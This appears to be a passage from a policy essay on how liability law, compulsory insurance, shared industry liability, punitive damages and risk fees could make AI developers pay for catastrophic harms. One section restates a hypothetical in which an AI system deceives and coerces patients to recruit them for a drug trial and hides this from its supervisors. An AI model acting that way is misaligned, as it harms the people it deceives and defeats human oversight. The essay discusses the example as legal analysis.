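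Other proposals would protect developers. Illinois's SB 3444, a 2026 bill, would shield developers of the largest models from liability for disasters they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. A merely careless developer that met this condition would owe nothing for the harms most likely to exceed its assets. In Congress, the House voted in 2025 for a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. The White House revived the idea in March 2026, recommending that Congress stop states from penalizing developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. If Congress agreed, this could block much of the state law described here.

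### European liability

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, a question that American courts have left open. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer cannot reduce its liability just because a third party's act contributed to the harm.

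The hospital would still get nothing for its own losses, because only individuals can claim. Compensation covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used professionally. A patient hurt during the attack could claim, but would need to show that the model was defective, and an ordinary coding model that the attacker had deceived might not be. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still govern earlier ones.

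The exemption for free and open-source software covers only software supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that posts a model for other researchers is probably exempt, but a company that charges for the software, or takes users' personal data for most purposes in exchange, is not. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a company that gives weights away to attract customers to a different service. Models that come without source code, or with licences that restrict their use, may not count as open-source software.

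A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial product is liable for the model's defects. The customer can therefore sue that company, but the victim of an attacker who downloaded the model directly cannot. For products made outside the EU, victims can normally sue an importer or the manufacturer's representative, but a free download from a foreign website may involve neither.

A second proposed law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier by helping victims obtain evidence and, in some cases, presuming that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A hospital that wants compensation for its own losses must therefore rely on national law.

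### Should open source receive special treatment?

Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares the supposed immunity of open-source developers to an old rule that protected charities. For much of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, many American courts would not let injured patients sue charitable hospitals. Most states later abandoned the rule because carelessness does as much harm in a charitable hospital as in a for-profit one. Choi accepts that giving away a model can be generous and very useful, but argues that this does not remove the ordinary reasons for requiring due care.

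Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also questions the usefulness of open models. A former lawyer at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes such models, he finds little evidence that they benefit society more than closed ones and doubts that they weaken the largest companies' hold on the market. He would keep a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research that meets strict conditions. Much of his argument concerns copyright, privacy and breach of contract, so it bears less directly on violent crime or cyberattacks.

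The main argument for special treatment is that full liability does not account for benefits to others. An exemption might also help small projects survive without weakening deterrence much, since their owners could not pay a large judgment anyway.

Many American states limit the liability of landowners who let the public walk or fish on their land for free, because the owners might otherwise close it. But those laws mainly concern visitors, who chose to come and benefited from the access. An open-source licence that disclaims responsibility similarly binds people who choose to use the software, but the hospital's patients never accepted it and may never have heard of the model.

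Atkinson's research exemption would be easier to justify if it depended on how dangerous the model was as well as on who released it. A university that publishes a small model for studying grammar creates little risk for strangers. It would create far more by publishing a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and its lack of a profit motive would not reduce that risk. Negligence law can already distinguish between these cases, because the care it requires depends on the foreseeable risk.

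## Can insurance or shared liability supply the missing money?

If a hospital wins damages that a developer cannot pay, an insurer or the rest of the AI industry might pay them instead. Either could compensate victims if it had enough money, but this would make developers act more safely only if careless ones had to pay more or could not release their models.

As Shavell showed, a judgment-proof firm has little reason to buy full cover voluntarily, since part of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. A partial policy can be an even worse deal. If the $5 billion developer bought $20 billion of cover against a $200 billion catastrophe, the catastrophe would still bankrupt it. The whole premium would go towards compensating victims, with no benefit to the owners, so they would buy the policy only if the law required it.

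### Compulsory insurance

Shavell's Proposition 3 concerns a law that makes injurers buy full liability insurance. If insurers can observe care and base premiums on it, injurers take the best level of care, because any precaution worth its cost saves them more in premiums than they spend on it. If insurers cannot observe care, injurers take none, since the policy pays for all the harm and the premium stays the same however careful they are.

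Insurance can make a firm less careful than it would be with only its own money at risk. Shavell imagines an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of liability insurance for a nuclear plant. If extra safety inspections would not lower its premium, the company might skip them. Without insurance, it would have $200 million to lose and might pay for the inspections.

The table applies this reasoning to the $5 billion developer, with amounts in millions of dollars. A flat premium does not change with the developer's precautions, although the insurer predicts them correctly. All premiums equal the insurer's expected payout.

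| Compulsory cover | Safety regime chosen | Premium | Gain needed for release | Expected cost to society if it releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic | 0 | 60 | 2,010 |
| $20 billion, premium follows care | Advanced | 100 | 175 | 1,050 |
| $20 billion, flat premium | Basic | 200 | 258 | 2,010 |
| $35 billion, premium follows care | Comprehensive | 35 | 240 | 400 |
| $200 billion, premium follows care | Comprehensive | 200 | 400 | 400 |
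| $200 billion, flat premium | None | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

With $20 billion of cover and a premium that depends on how much care it takes, the developer behaves as if it had $25 billion to lose, so it moves from the $10 million regime to the $50 million one. If the premium is flat, it stays with the $10 million regime. The law would have to require about $32.5 billion of cover to make the comprehensive regime worthwhile for the developer, which is more than any single company can buy.

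An insurer could also refuse to cover a developer that had not adopted the comprehensive regime. But an insurer has no financial interest in harm above its policy limit. If it can lose at most $20 billion, it gains only $80 million when the developer upgrades from the advanced regime, and the developer gains about $20 million. Together, these gains are less than the upgrade's $150 million cost, so a competing insurer could win the customer by setting a weaker safety requirement.

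A flat premium still does some good, because the developer will release the model only if it expects to gain at least $258 million, up from $60 million without the premium. With full cover, the developer takes no precautions, but the minimum gain rises to $4 billion, which is what the release would cost society.

Insurance also depends on liability. Comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argue that without liability, insurance probably won't make companies bear their costs. If victims win only 15 percent of the time, as in the earlier illustration, the fair premium for any given level of care is 85 percent lower than if they always won. The developer with $20 billion of cover is then back in the basic regime.

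### Minimum assets

A government could instead let only companies with a certain amount of money release powerful models. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, compares this policy with compulsory insurance. An asset requirement keeps out the firms with the weakest reasons to be careful, but it also keeps out some that could pay for the expected harm but not for the full harm if it happened. His earlier paper gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but has an expected damage of only about $100,000. A law requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who was willing to pay $100,000 for the risk and might have run the plant fairly safely. Shavell proves that the best asset requirement is always lower than the possible harm.

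One of his examples shows how requiring insurance can work better than requiring a minimum level of assets. With his numbers read as thousands of dollars, an activity has a 10 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. Two-thirds of the people who might do it would gain $5,000 and the rest would gain $15,000, so only the second group should go ahead. Requiring $50,000 in assets keeps out the first group, but it also keeps out anyone in the second group who owns less than that. If the law instead requires full insurance coverage, the activity costs each person $10,000 in premiums and expected liability. The first group then drops out, and anyone in the second group who has $10,000 can take part.

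When insurers cannot observe care, an asset requirement may be the better policy. Suppose someone with $50,000 can cut the chance of a ruinous accident from 15 to 10 percent through effort worth $2,490. The effort reduces the person's expected loss by $2,500, so they make it. But after paying an insurance premium of more than $200, they have too little left to lose for the effort to be worthwhile. A premium can have the same effect on a developer. A developer with $8.05 billion chooses the advanced safety regime when it is uninsured, but a flat premium of $100 million would take it below the $8 billion at which that regime is worth its cost.

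Shavell notes that firms, unlike individuals, can borrow against future profits to pay a premium. Full compulsory insurance is therefore the right policy for firms that endanger strangers, if insurers can observe how much care the firms take. Firms can also raise capital to meet an asset requirement, which makes a high requirement less harmful, though still costly. In the $200 billion example, the $5 billion developer could reach the comprehensive regime either by raising another $32.5 billion or by buying that much cover for about $33 million. Even if tying up that capital cost only 1 percent a year, the developer would pay $325 million a year.

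An asset requirement is also awkward to apply to public weights. A developer could show that it had $37.5 billion on the day it published a model, then pay it out to shareholders a month later. The law would have to make the developer keep the money for as long as people might use the model.

### Can insurers tell which developers are careful?

The best evidence that insurance or shared liability might supply the missing money comes from the Texas drilling law, under which insurers charged risky firms several times as much as safe ones. But an oil well's risk is much easier to judge than an AI model's, and Schwarcz and Wolff (*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, 2025) think cyber insurance is a better guide.

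In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to work out how to expand cyber insurance. The hope was that insurers would learn from past claims which precautions worked and give discounts to companies that took them. The market grew, but most insurers still set prices by a company's revenue and industry. They rely on long questionnaires, which can show whether a company encrypts its data but not whether it does so properly. Good data was scarce because companies hid attacks and attackers kept changing their methods. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers.

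Schwarcz and Wolff explain that an insurer may avoid collecting details of an incident because a plaintiff could obtain and use them against the insurer's customer. They expect AI insurers to have the same problems and conclude that only rules imposed in advance are likely to change how companies protect their models.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and generally insist on certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. AI insurers could pay experts to attack a model and see what they can make it do, which is much cheaper than testing a nuclear reactor to failure. Trout also argues that even crudely priced premiums rise as a company does more business, which would slow the race to release models.

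The figures in the table partly support both sides. A developer that pays a flat premium takes no more care than before, as Schwarcz and Wolff predict, but needs a much larger gain to justify release, as Trout predicts. However, a premium based on revenue would do little to discourage a developer from giving its weights away, since the release might bring in no revenue.

### What insurers were selling in 2025 and 2026

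Ordinary business policies used to cover many AI risks without mentioning them. In Trout's 2025 account, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the problems AI had caused so far, such as false statements and copyright violations. Coverage for catastrophes was more limited, because policies almost always excluded acts of war, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they capped the payment for any one claim.

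Insurers then began to exclude AI more widely. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI that insurers could use from January 2026. In August, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) suggested that insurers were preparing to exclude AI risk. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most business customers had not checked whether they were still covered.

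Policies that don't mention AI are not much safer to rely on. Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, describes a market with no clear standard, in which this omission could lead to disputes over claims. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, wants the government to help build a market for AI insurance because he thinks it would speed up the use of AI.

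Start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's own employer have begun selling insurance to fill the gap. Trout says demand comes largely from businesses that want reassurance before they buy an unfamiliar AI product. A policy may help these customers without helping a stranger whom an attacker harms with the same model.

Large developers cannot buy nearly enough insurance to pay for a catastrophe. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 0.15 percent of a $200 billion catastrophe. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company has also promised to cover some other parties'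 losses without limit, and claims under those promises could compete with victims' claims for its money.

Premiums for catastrophe cover would be high. A cyber policy typically costs between 0.05 and 0.5 percent of its limit each year, and a policy covering a technology company's mistakes between 0.3 and 3 percent. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few might sell an AI developer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit. At that rate, a $500 million policy would cost $30 million to $50 million a year. Trout expected insurers to stop offering cover much above $500 million.

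At the same rate, a $20 billion policy would cost $1.2 billion to $2 billion a year, compared with a fair premium of $100 million under the advanced safety regime. The $5 billion developer could not afford this for long, so compulsory insurance at such prices would come close to a ban.

Insurers have some data for setting prices, but it mostly covers smaller harms. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Businesses that only use AI rarely appear in them. These cases may help insurers price future copyright claims, but not an attack on a power grid.

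### A mutual insurer for catastrophes

Trout thinks the government should require insurance, but only from the few developers at the frontier and only for specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more from an insurer with a strong financial rating, and the policy could not exclude biological attacks or failures of critical infrastructure. The law would also bar captives, which are insurance companies that a firm owns to insure itself, because they have little independence from the parent firm and would be a poor check on it.

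Trout thinks a broader law with lower coverage limits would achieve much less. If every company that used AI had to buy $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete for the business, put little effort into studying catastrophes and wait to see what claims came in.

Since ordinary insurers would probably not sell the larger policies, Trout wants developers to form a mutual, a non-profit insurer that its customers own. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members and return any surplus to the members. As the only insurer in the market, it would also keep more of the benefit of its safety research, because there would be no competing insurers to copy it. If developers could not agree to form a mutual, the government could make ordinary insurers provide the cover together through a joint underwriting association.

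The premium on a $2 billion policy would not by itself change the $5 billion developer's behaviour. With $7 billion at stake, the developer would still choose the basic regime, which would cost it $80 million against $85 million for the advanced one. It would need $3 billion of cover to switch. Trout's proposal therefore depends more on what the insurer inspects and requires than on the money it puts at risk.

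The two kinds of insurer also differ in where their money comes from. A mutual relies on its members, unless it can buy insurance of its own. Five developers each paying in $200 million a year would need 20 years to build up $20 billion, and a catastrophe before then might leave none of them able to add more. A joint underwriting association could draw on the wider American property and liability insurance industry, which has around $1.1 trillion in capital for all its risks. Trout prefers the mutual because it should do more to prevent accidents, but the association would probably do more to compensate victims.

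Trout also warns that a monopoly insurer may have the wrong incentives under a negligence rule. Courts often judge a company by its industry's usual practice, so the insurer could limit its members' liability by keeping that standard low. It would want every developer to meet the standard but might have little interest in raising it. Under strict liability, it would gain more from research that made the whole industry safer.

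### The nuclear precedent

The United States has required a form of shared insurance for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Congress wanted private companies to build reactors, but the companies would not accept unlimited liability. The act encouraged investment by capping what each operator could owe, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Compensation for victims now comes from several layers of funding.

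| Layer | Who pays | Amount available for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Shared payments after an accident | All 95 reactors in the pool, up to about $158 million each | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | All 95 reactors, up to about $7.9 million each | About $750 million |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No fixed amount |

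In January 2024, the first layer rose from $450 million, according to the American Nuclear Society. The Congressional Research Service (2025) calls the second layer a form of self-insurance by the industry. Operators pay nothing into it beforehand. After a large accident they would pay in annual instalments, but they have never had to. The first layer covered the claims and legal costs from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which came to about $71 million.

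Together the layers provide more than $16 billion, about 8 percent of the cost of a $200 billion catastrophe. The operators owe nothing beyond that. Critics regard this limit as a subsidy because companies would otherwise have to insure against the rest or risk losing their assets. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated in 1990 that the subsidy was worth about $22 million per reactor each year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. The estimates differ so much largely because they depend on how likely a very large accident is, and there have been too few such accidents to know. An estimate for AI would have the same problem.

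Insurers have nevertheless been active in nuclear safety. American Nuclear Insurers, which provides the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Trout reports that by the 1970s insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. Their estimate turned out to be roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated once in every 20,000 years.

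The second layer gives operators a reason to watch one another, since each could owe up to $158 million per reactor for another operator's accident. After Three Mile Island they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and lets executives compare their results. But operators also feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power, and the government was regulating them closely, so it is hard to know how much the shared payments contributed.

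AI has far fewer companies to share the cost. Six developers would have to promise $2.5 billion each to match the $15 billion layer. Anthropic could easily afford that, but a company the size of Mistral could not.

### Making rivals pay the rest

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay for all the damage, the others should pay the rest. The proposal is based on state guaranty associations, through which American insurers pay the customers of an insurer that has failed. Riskier developers would owe larger shares, set by a formula that uses measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

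Suppose the $5 billion developer has four larger rivals worth $50 billion each. After a $200 billion catastrophe, the developer would lose its $5 billion, and the rivals would split the remaining $195 billion, owing $48.75 billion each. The victims would receive full compensation unless the catastrophe had also destroyed the rivals' value.

The small developer would have no new reason to be careful, because it would still lose only $5 billion. The proposal would instead give its rivals a reason to make it safer, since their expected payments would fall by about $1.76 billion if it replaced the basic safety regime with the comprehensive one. The change would cost the small developer $145 million after accounting for its own lower risk, so its rivals could pay it that amount to upgrade and still save about $1.6 billion.

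Each rival would prefer to let the others pay. With only four rivals, free riding might not be a serious obstacle, because each would save about $439 million and could profitably pay the whole $145 million alone. With 13 or more equal rivals, none would save enough to pay alone, so they would need an agreement. Paying careless firms to improve also rewards them for having been careless, so the rivals would probably rather make safety a condition of something the small developer wants, such as cheaper insurance from a mutual.

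Friedman recognizes that developers may take more risks if others pay for the harm. The simplest safeguard is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own money first. But Friedman also considers keeping a firm afloat if, for example, it is close to an important advance in safety, which could weaken its incentive to take precautions. If the $5 billion developer had to pay only the first $900 million, it would take no precautions, since even the basic regime would cost it more than it saved. Friedman suggests that the firm could repay its rivals over time, which would restore some of the incentive.

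Dividing the cost by computing power and revenue creates another kind of free riding. A developer that spends $200 million on safety makes a catastrophe less likely, but its share of the bill for other firms' catastrophes stays the same. Cyber insurance premiums have a similar problem. A better formula would include the results of safety tests, but someone independent would have to run them.

Rivals would need to know a lot about one another to monitor safety well. Nuclear operators have traditionally sold electricity in different regions, so they could share information without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard details of their training methods. They might agree to let an outside auditor see this information, as Friedman suggests, but an auditor who depends on the industry for work may be reluctant to stop a release.

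Developers might also agree to compete less. Friedman would consider exempting safety agreements from antitrust law, which prohibits companies from conspiring to restrict competition. An agreement to share a method for detecting dangerous behavior seems harmless, but an agreement to delay new models could both reduce risk and protect the largest firms' profits. Trout notes that a mutual insurer would already have some protection under federal insurance law, although it could not organize a boycott or arbitrarily refuse members.

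Rivals could block a worthwhile release even if they had no wish to limit competition. The release in the earlier example brings the developer $300 million and other people another $300 million, at a total cost to society of $400 million. Under the comprehensive regime, the $5 billion developer would expect a profit of $95 million, and its rivals would expect to pay $195 million towards a catastrophe. Both sides would gain if the rivals paid the developer $100 million to cancel the release, but society would lose $200 million. The rivals, like a strictly liable developer, would count the harm but not the benefits to others.

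### Publishers outside the pool

Friedman does not discuss developers that publish model weights, and these developers pose a problem for both insurance and shared liability. A nuclear operator needs a licence to run a reactor, so it cannot avoid joining the pool, but a developer can publish a model for anyone to download without joining one.

If the pool paid for harm from nonmembers' models, its members would be insuring companies they could not inspect or discipline. If it did not, people harmed by those models would get nothing. A member could also leave its most dangerous work to a small company outside the pool, much as taxi owners split their fleets among separate companies to limit liability.

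A law could require publishers to join a shared liability scheme, but a formula based on revenue or computing power might charge them very little. A company that gives away a model earns no revenue from it, and someone who removes the model's safeguards may use hardly any computing power. Websites that distribute models could require proof of insurance before listing one, though people could still share copies elsewhere.

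Insurance would also have to work differently for a published model than for a hosted one. An insurer can press a host to keep monitoring users by threatening to raise its premium or cancel its policy. Once the weights are public, such threats can't make existing copies safer. Many liability policies cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force, so a publisher that stopped paying would leave later victims without cover. The law would probably have to make publishers buy many years of cover before release, and insurers would have to guess how people would use the model over that time.

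Even accurately priced insurance might not persuade a poor developer to host its model instead of publishing it. If only a host can adopt the comprehensive regime, the $5 billion developer with $20 billion of cover chooses the advanced regime whether it hosts or publishes, at a cost of $175 million. Hosting becomes cheaper than publishing only when the developer has more than $32.5 billion of cover.

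A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, takes a narrower approach than Friedman's. It would make every frontier developer that contributed to a model strictly liable for a catastrophe the model caused, and victims could collect the full amount from any of them. The developers would divide the cost among themselves according to how much each had contributed. The bill also assigns responsibility for open-weight releases. If a poor company modified a rich developer's public model, the rich developer would have to pay whatever the modifier could not. The bill would not help if the only frontier developer in the chain was a foreign company with no assets the victims could reach.

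## Can the cost be imposed before the catastrophe?

Insurance and shared liability stop working once the harm exceeds what insurers and rival developers can pay. The worst disasters might leave no court to award damages. A developer will take such harm into account only if it has to pay for the risk, or obey a safety rule, before the catastrophe happens. Weil would charge developers after smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Trout would charge a fee for the risk itself, and Ramakrishnan wants the law to require precautions before release.

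### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil imagines an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm. They sue, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would make the developer pay that $2 billion now, by giving each patient $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensation.

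The developer could never pay for the $1 trillion catastrophe, but it may be able to pay a $2 billion award. This award charges for harm that did not happen, unlike the damages multiplier used when injurers may escape suit, which makes up for harm that went unpunished.

Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, so courts might begin by treating larger harms as uninsurable. If a developer showed that it could insure against $100 billion of harm, ordinary damages would cover harms up to that level, and courts would count only larger harms when calculating punitive damages.

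Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each plaintiff's share, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected uninsurable harm from the developer's conduct. CP is the plaintiff's own compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from that conduct. EP is an elasticity that measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average elasticity across all compensable injuries. The elasticity is 1 if precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10 percent.

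Suppose a model with an N of $2 billion contributes to two crimes that each do $50 million of harm. In one, an attacker gets around the model's safeguards and shuts down a hospital's computers. In the other, fraudsters use the model to write ordinary scam letters. Precautions against the hospital attack would also prevent much worse attacks, so they have an elasticity of 1. Precautions against scam letters have an elasticity of 0.2, which makes the average 0.6. The hospital gets half of N multiplied by 1/0.6, or about $1.67 billion, and the scam victims get half of N multiplied by 0.2/0.6, or about $333 million.

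Now suppose the developer finds a way to block the scam letters that, unlike the usual precautions, doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe. N stays at $2 billion, and the hospital gets all of it. The developer saves $50 million in compensation but pays the same punitive damages.

### When the smaller accident is unlikely

Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests that juries could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, since the developer would presumably withdraw the system after it failed. The two figures differ a great deal if the smaller accident was unlikely. If the accident had a 10 percent chance of happening and the developer would have to pay $2 billion afterward, its expected payment was only $200 million. To raise the expected payment to $2 billion, the court would have to award $20 billion, which the developer may not have.

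The table applies both methods, under strict liability, to the $5 billion developer in the $200 billion example. It assumes juries estimate N correctly and precautions do not change the chance of the smaller accident, and it omits compensation for that accident. Costs are in millions of dollars and include safety spending. Without punitive damages, the firm chooses the basic safety regime, at a cost of $60 million.

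| Chance of a smaller accident that leads to an award | Regime chosen if the jury uses expected harm | Firm's expected cost | Regime chosen if the jury uses actual harm | Firm's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Comprehensive | 405 | Comprehensive | 405 |
| 10% | Comprehensive | 405 | Advanced | 175 |
| 5% | Basic | 310 | Advanced | 125 |
| 1% | Basic | 110 | Basic | 80 |

If the smaller accident is certain, Weil's proposal almost completely solves the judgment-proof problem. The firm chooses the best regime and releases the model only if it expects to gain at least about $400 million, which is what the release costs society. With expected harm, this remains true until the chance of an award falls to about 7 percent.

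At 5 percent, the larger award produces less care than the smaller one. It would bankrupt the firm under either the basic or the advanced regime, so the firm has little reason to pay for the advanced one. The smaller award leaves the firm solvent, so the firm has a reason to reduce the risk. But it also makes release cheaper, so the firm will release the model for a gain of $125 million even though the release costs society $1.05 billion.

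Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if smaller accidents are unlikely to come before catastrophes. The chance in the table is the chance of an award, which is lower than the chance of an accident because victims have to trace the harm to the model and win their case. If half of all dangerous models caused a smaller accident first, and victims won 15 percent of the time, the chance of an award would be 7.5 percent, barely enough for the $5 billion firm. It would be lower still for models with public weights. Cyberattacks come in all sizes, so a model that could help shut down a national power grid would probably contribute to smaller losses first. But a group that used a model to make a biological weapon might not cause any smaller harm beforehand.

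The developer may also try to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger. Suppose N is $2 billion and a smaller accident costing $100 million is certain, so the developer expects to pay $2.1 billion. It then finds a way to cut the chance of the smaller accident to 10 percent without reducing the risk of catastrophe. If the accident happened anyway, total damages under the formula would be $20.1 billion. A developer with $240 billion would expect to pay $2.01 billion, saving only $90 million, which matches the reduction in expected harm. A developer with $5 billion would expect to pay $500 million, saving $1.6 billion.

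A lawsuit over the smaller accident can itself make a developer more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a firm facing ruin has a reason to gamble while the case is pending. If the $5 billion developer expects to lose $4.5 billion in court, it has only $500 million left to lose, and rushing out a risky new model might earn enough to save it. Weil's larger awards would put more developers in this position.

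### Would the courts allow such awards?

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which victims of AI accidents could seldom prove. Constitutional due process also limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensation. In the drug trial, punitive damages would be 200 times compensation. Under the limit that Calandrillo criticized, ten times compensation, the patients would get $100 million in punitive damages, or 5 percent of the expected harm from the catastrophe.

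The Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not parties to the case. Nearly all the victims of Weil's hypothetical catastrophe would not be parties.

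Trout (2024) warns in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the proposal might be unconstitutional and would require a major change to all of tort law. Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could make this change. A statute could drop the malice requirement, but it could not remove the constitutional limits.

The patients would also receive 200 times their loss for a disaster that never happened. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) discusses sending part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. The developer would pay the same total, so this would not weaken deterrence, but victims who received less would have less reason to sue.

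### Estimating a disaster that did not happen

To estimate N, Weil would have testers list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the model is capable of it and the chance that a capable model would do it. If the first chance is 1 percent, the second is 10 percent and the harm is $1 trillion, that way adds $1 billion to N. The total is a minimum, since the testers will have missed some ways. The jury would ask what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model.

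Estimates of the expected harm could vary enormously. AXRP's host notes that American regulators value a human life at about $10 million. At that value, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people is an expected harm of $80 billion, while a one-in-100-million chance is $800 million. Experts' estimates of the danger from AI differ by much more than a factor of 100, so each side could probably find a respectable expert witness to support its preferred figure.

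Weil thinks juries can make large errors without weakening deterrence, as long as they don't consistently err in one direction, because the developer responds to the average award it expects. This is true of a developer that can pay any award. But if N is $4 billion and juries are equally likely to put it at $1 billion or $7 billion, the $5 billion developer would pay either $1 billion or $5 billion, an average of $3 billion. Trout also worries that developers would find good lawyers a safer investment than safety work.

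Weil answers that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury has the advantage of having seen how the system failed. This is a fair reply to anyone who prefers regulation because juries have to guess. But an unsure regulator can order more tests before release, while a jury has to choose a figure from the evidence the two sides present.

### A fee for the risk

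A firm that could not pay for a disaster can often pay a charge equal to the expected harm. Shavell gives the example of a firm with $100,000 whose pollution has a 1 percent chance of doing $1 million of harm. The firm could pay only a tenth of the harm if it occurred, but it could easily pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm.

In the $200 billion example, the expected harm is $4 billion with no safety regime and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The $5 billion developer could pay either amount. If it had to pay a fee equal to the expected harm, it would choose the comprehensive regime, at a total cost of $400 million for the regime and the fee, and would release the model only if it stood to gain more than that. The fee would have this effect without a smaller accident or a successful lawsuit happening first.

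Trout's plan is a version of this tax. The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Any developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. Trout measures size by effective compute, which is the amount of calculation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey. For example, they would estimate the chance that a model trained with a given amount of compute would cause a particular disaster within a given time. Most of the experts would be independent, but developers would also have to answer, because they know things outsiders do not.

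To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay the experts using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts what the others will say. Experts earn more if their answer is more common than the group predicted. If the group predicts that 20 percent of experts will put a risk above 1 percent, and 30 percent do, those 30 percent earn a bonus. In theory, experts who expect nearly everyone else to be honest earn the most by being honest too.

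A developer would still want to understate the risk to lower its fee. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting that developer's fee. Each developer could then affect only its rivals' fees, so it would have no reason to understate their risks unless the developers all agreed to. The government would fine developers for such agreements and reward people who reported them.

Part of the money would pay for safety research. Developers would contribute to the projects they found most useful, and the government would add more to projects with many contributors. The usual formula adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to get a project's total funding. A project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million, $12 million of it from the government, while a project that received $4 million from one developer would get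 no public money. The formula favours research that helps the whole industry, which each developer would otherwise prefer to leave to the others.

The fee would work better if it fell when a developer became more careful. Trout criticizes the old federal fees for nuclear plants because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, so safer operation did not reduce them. A fee based only on compute would have a similar fault, because a developer could lower it by training a smaller model but not by testing the model for longer. If the government also covered all the harm, the $5 billion developer would take no precautions, just as with a flat insurance premium. To avoid this, the experts would have to judge how careful each developer was, which is much harder than estimating the average danger from models of a certain size.

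The fee would also have to reflect how a developer planned to release its model. Trout would charge for training, so a developer would otherwise pay the same whether it hosted the model or published the weights. Someone who removed a public model's safeguards would pay little or nothing, as they would under a shared liability scheme based on computing power.

Weil prefers liability to a tax because nobody can measure how much a particular decision by an AI lab adds to total risk, the way they can for a ton of carbon dioxide. Ordinary strict liability avoids this problem because the court only has to measure harm that has happened. But Weil's punitive damages require the same kind of estimate as Trout's fee. The fee applies even to models that never have a smaller accident, though a jury would know more about the system that failed. For a disaster that might come without warning, such as a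 biological attack, the fee seems better. It would deter developers even from risking human extinction, after which, as Trout notes, the government could not pay anyone either.

### When rules work better than lawsuits

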